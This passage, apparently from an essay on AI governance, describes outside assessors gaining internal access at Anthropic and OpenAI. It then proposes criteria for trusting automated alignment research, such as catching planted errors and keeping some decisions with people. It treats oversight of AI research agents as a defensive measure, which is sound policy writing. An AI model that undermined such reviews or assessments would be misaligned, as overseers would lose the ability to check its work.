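Outside assessors are also gaining more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. With enough access, such assessors could write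 the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

Neither company appears to have published a criterion for trusting automated alignment research. A useful one would specify how many planted errors reviewers must catch, how accurate the agents' assessments of earlier models must have been, and which decisions people will keep making if the agents fall short. A company would find it easier to set these requirements fairly before it has agents it wants to rely on.
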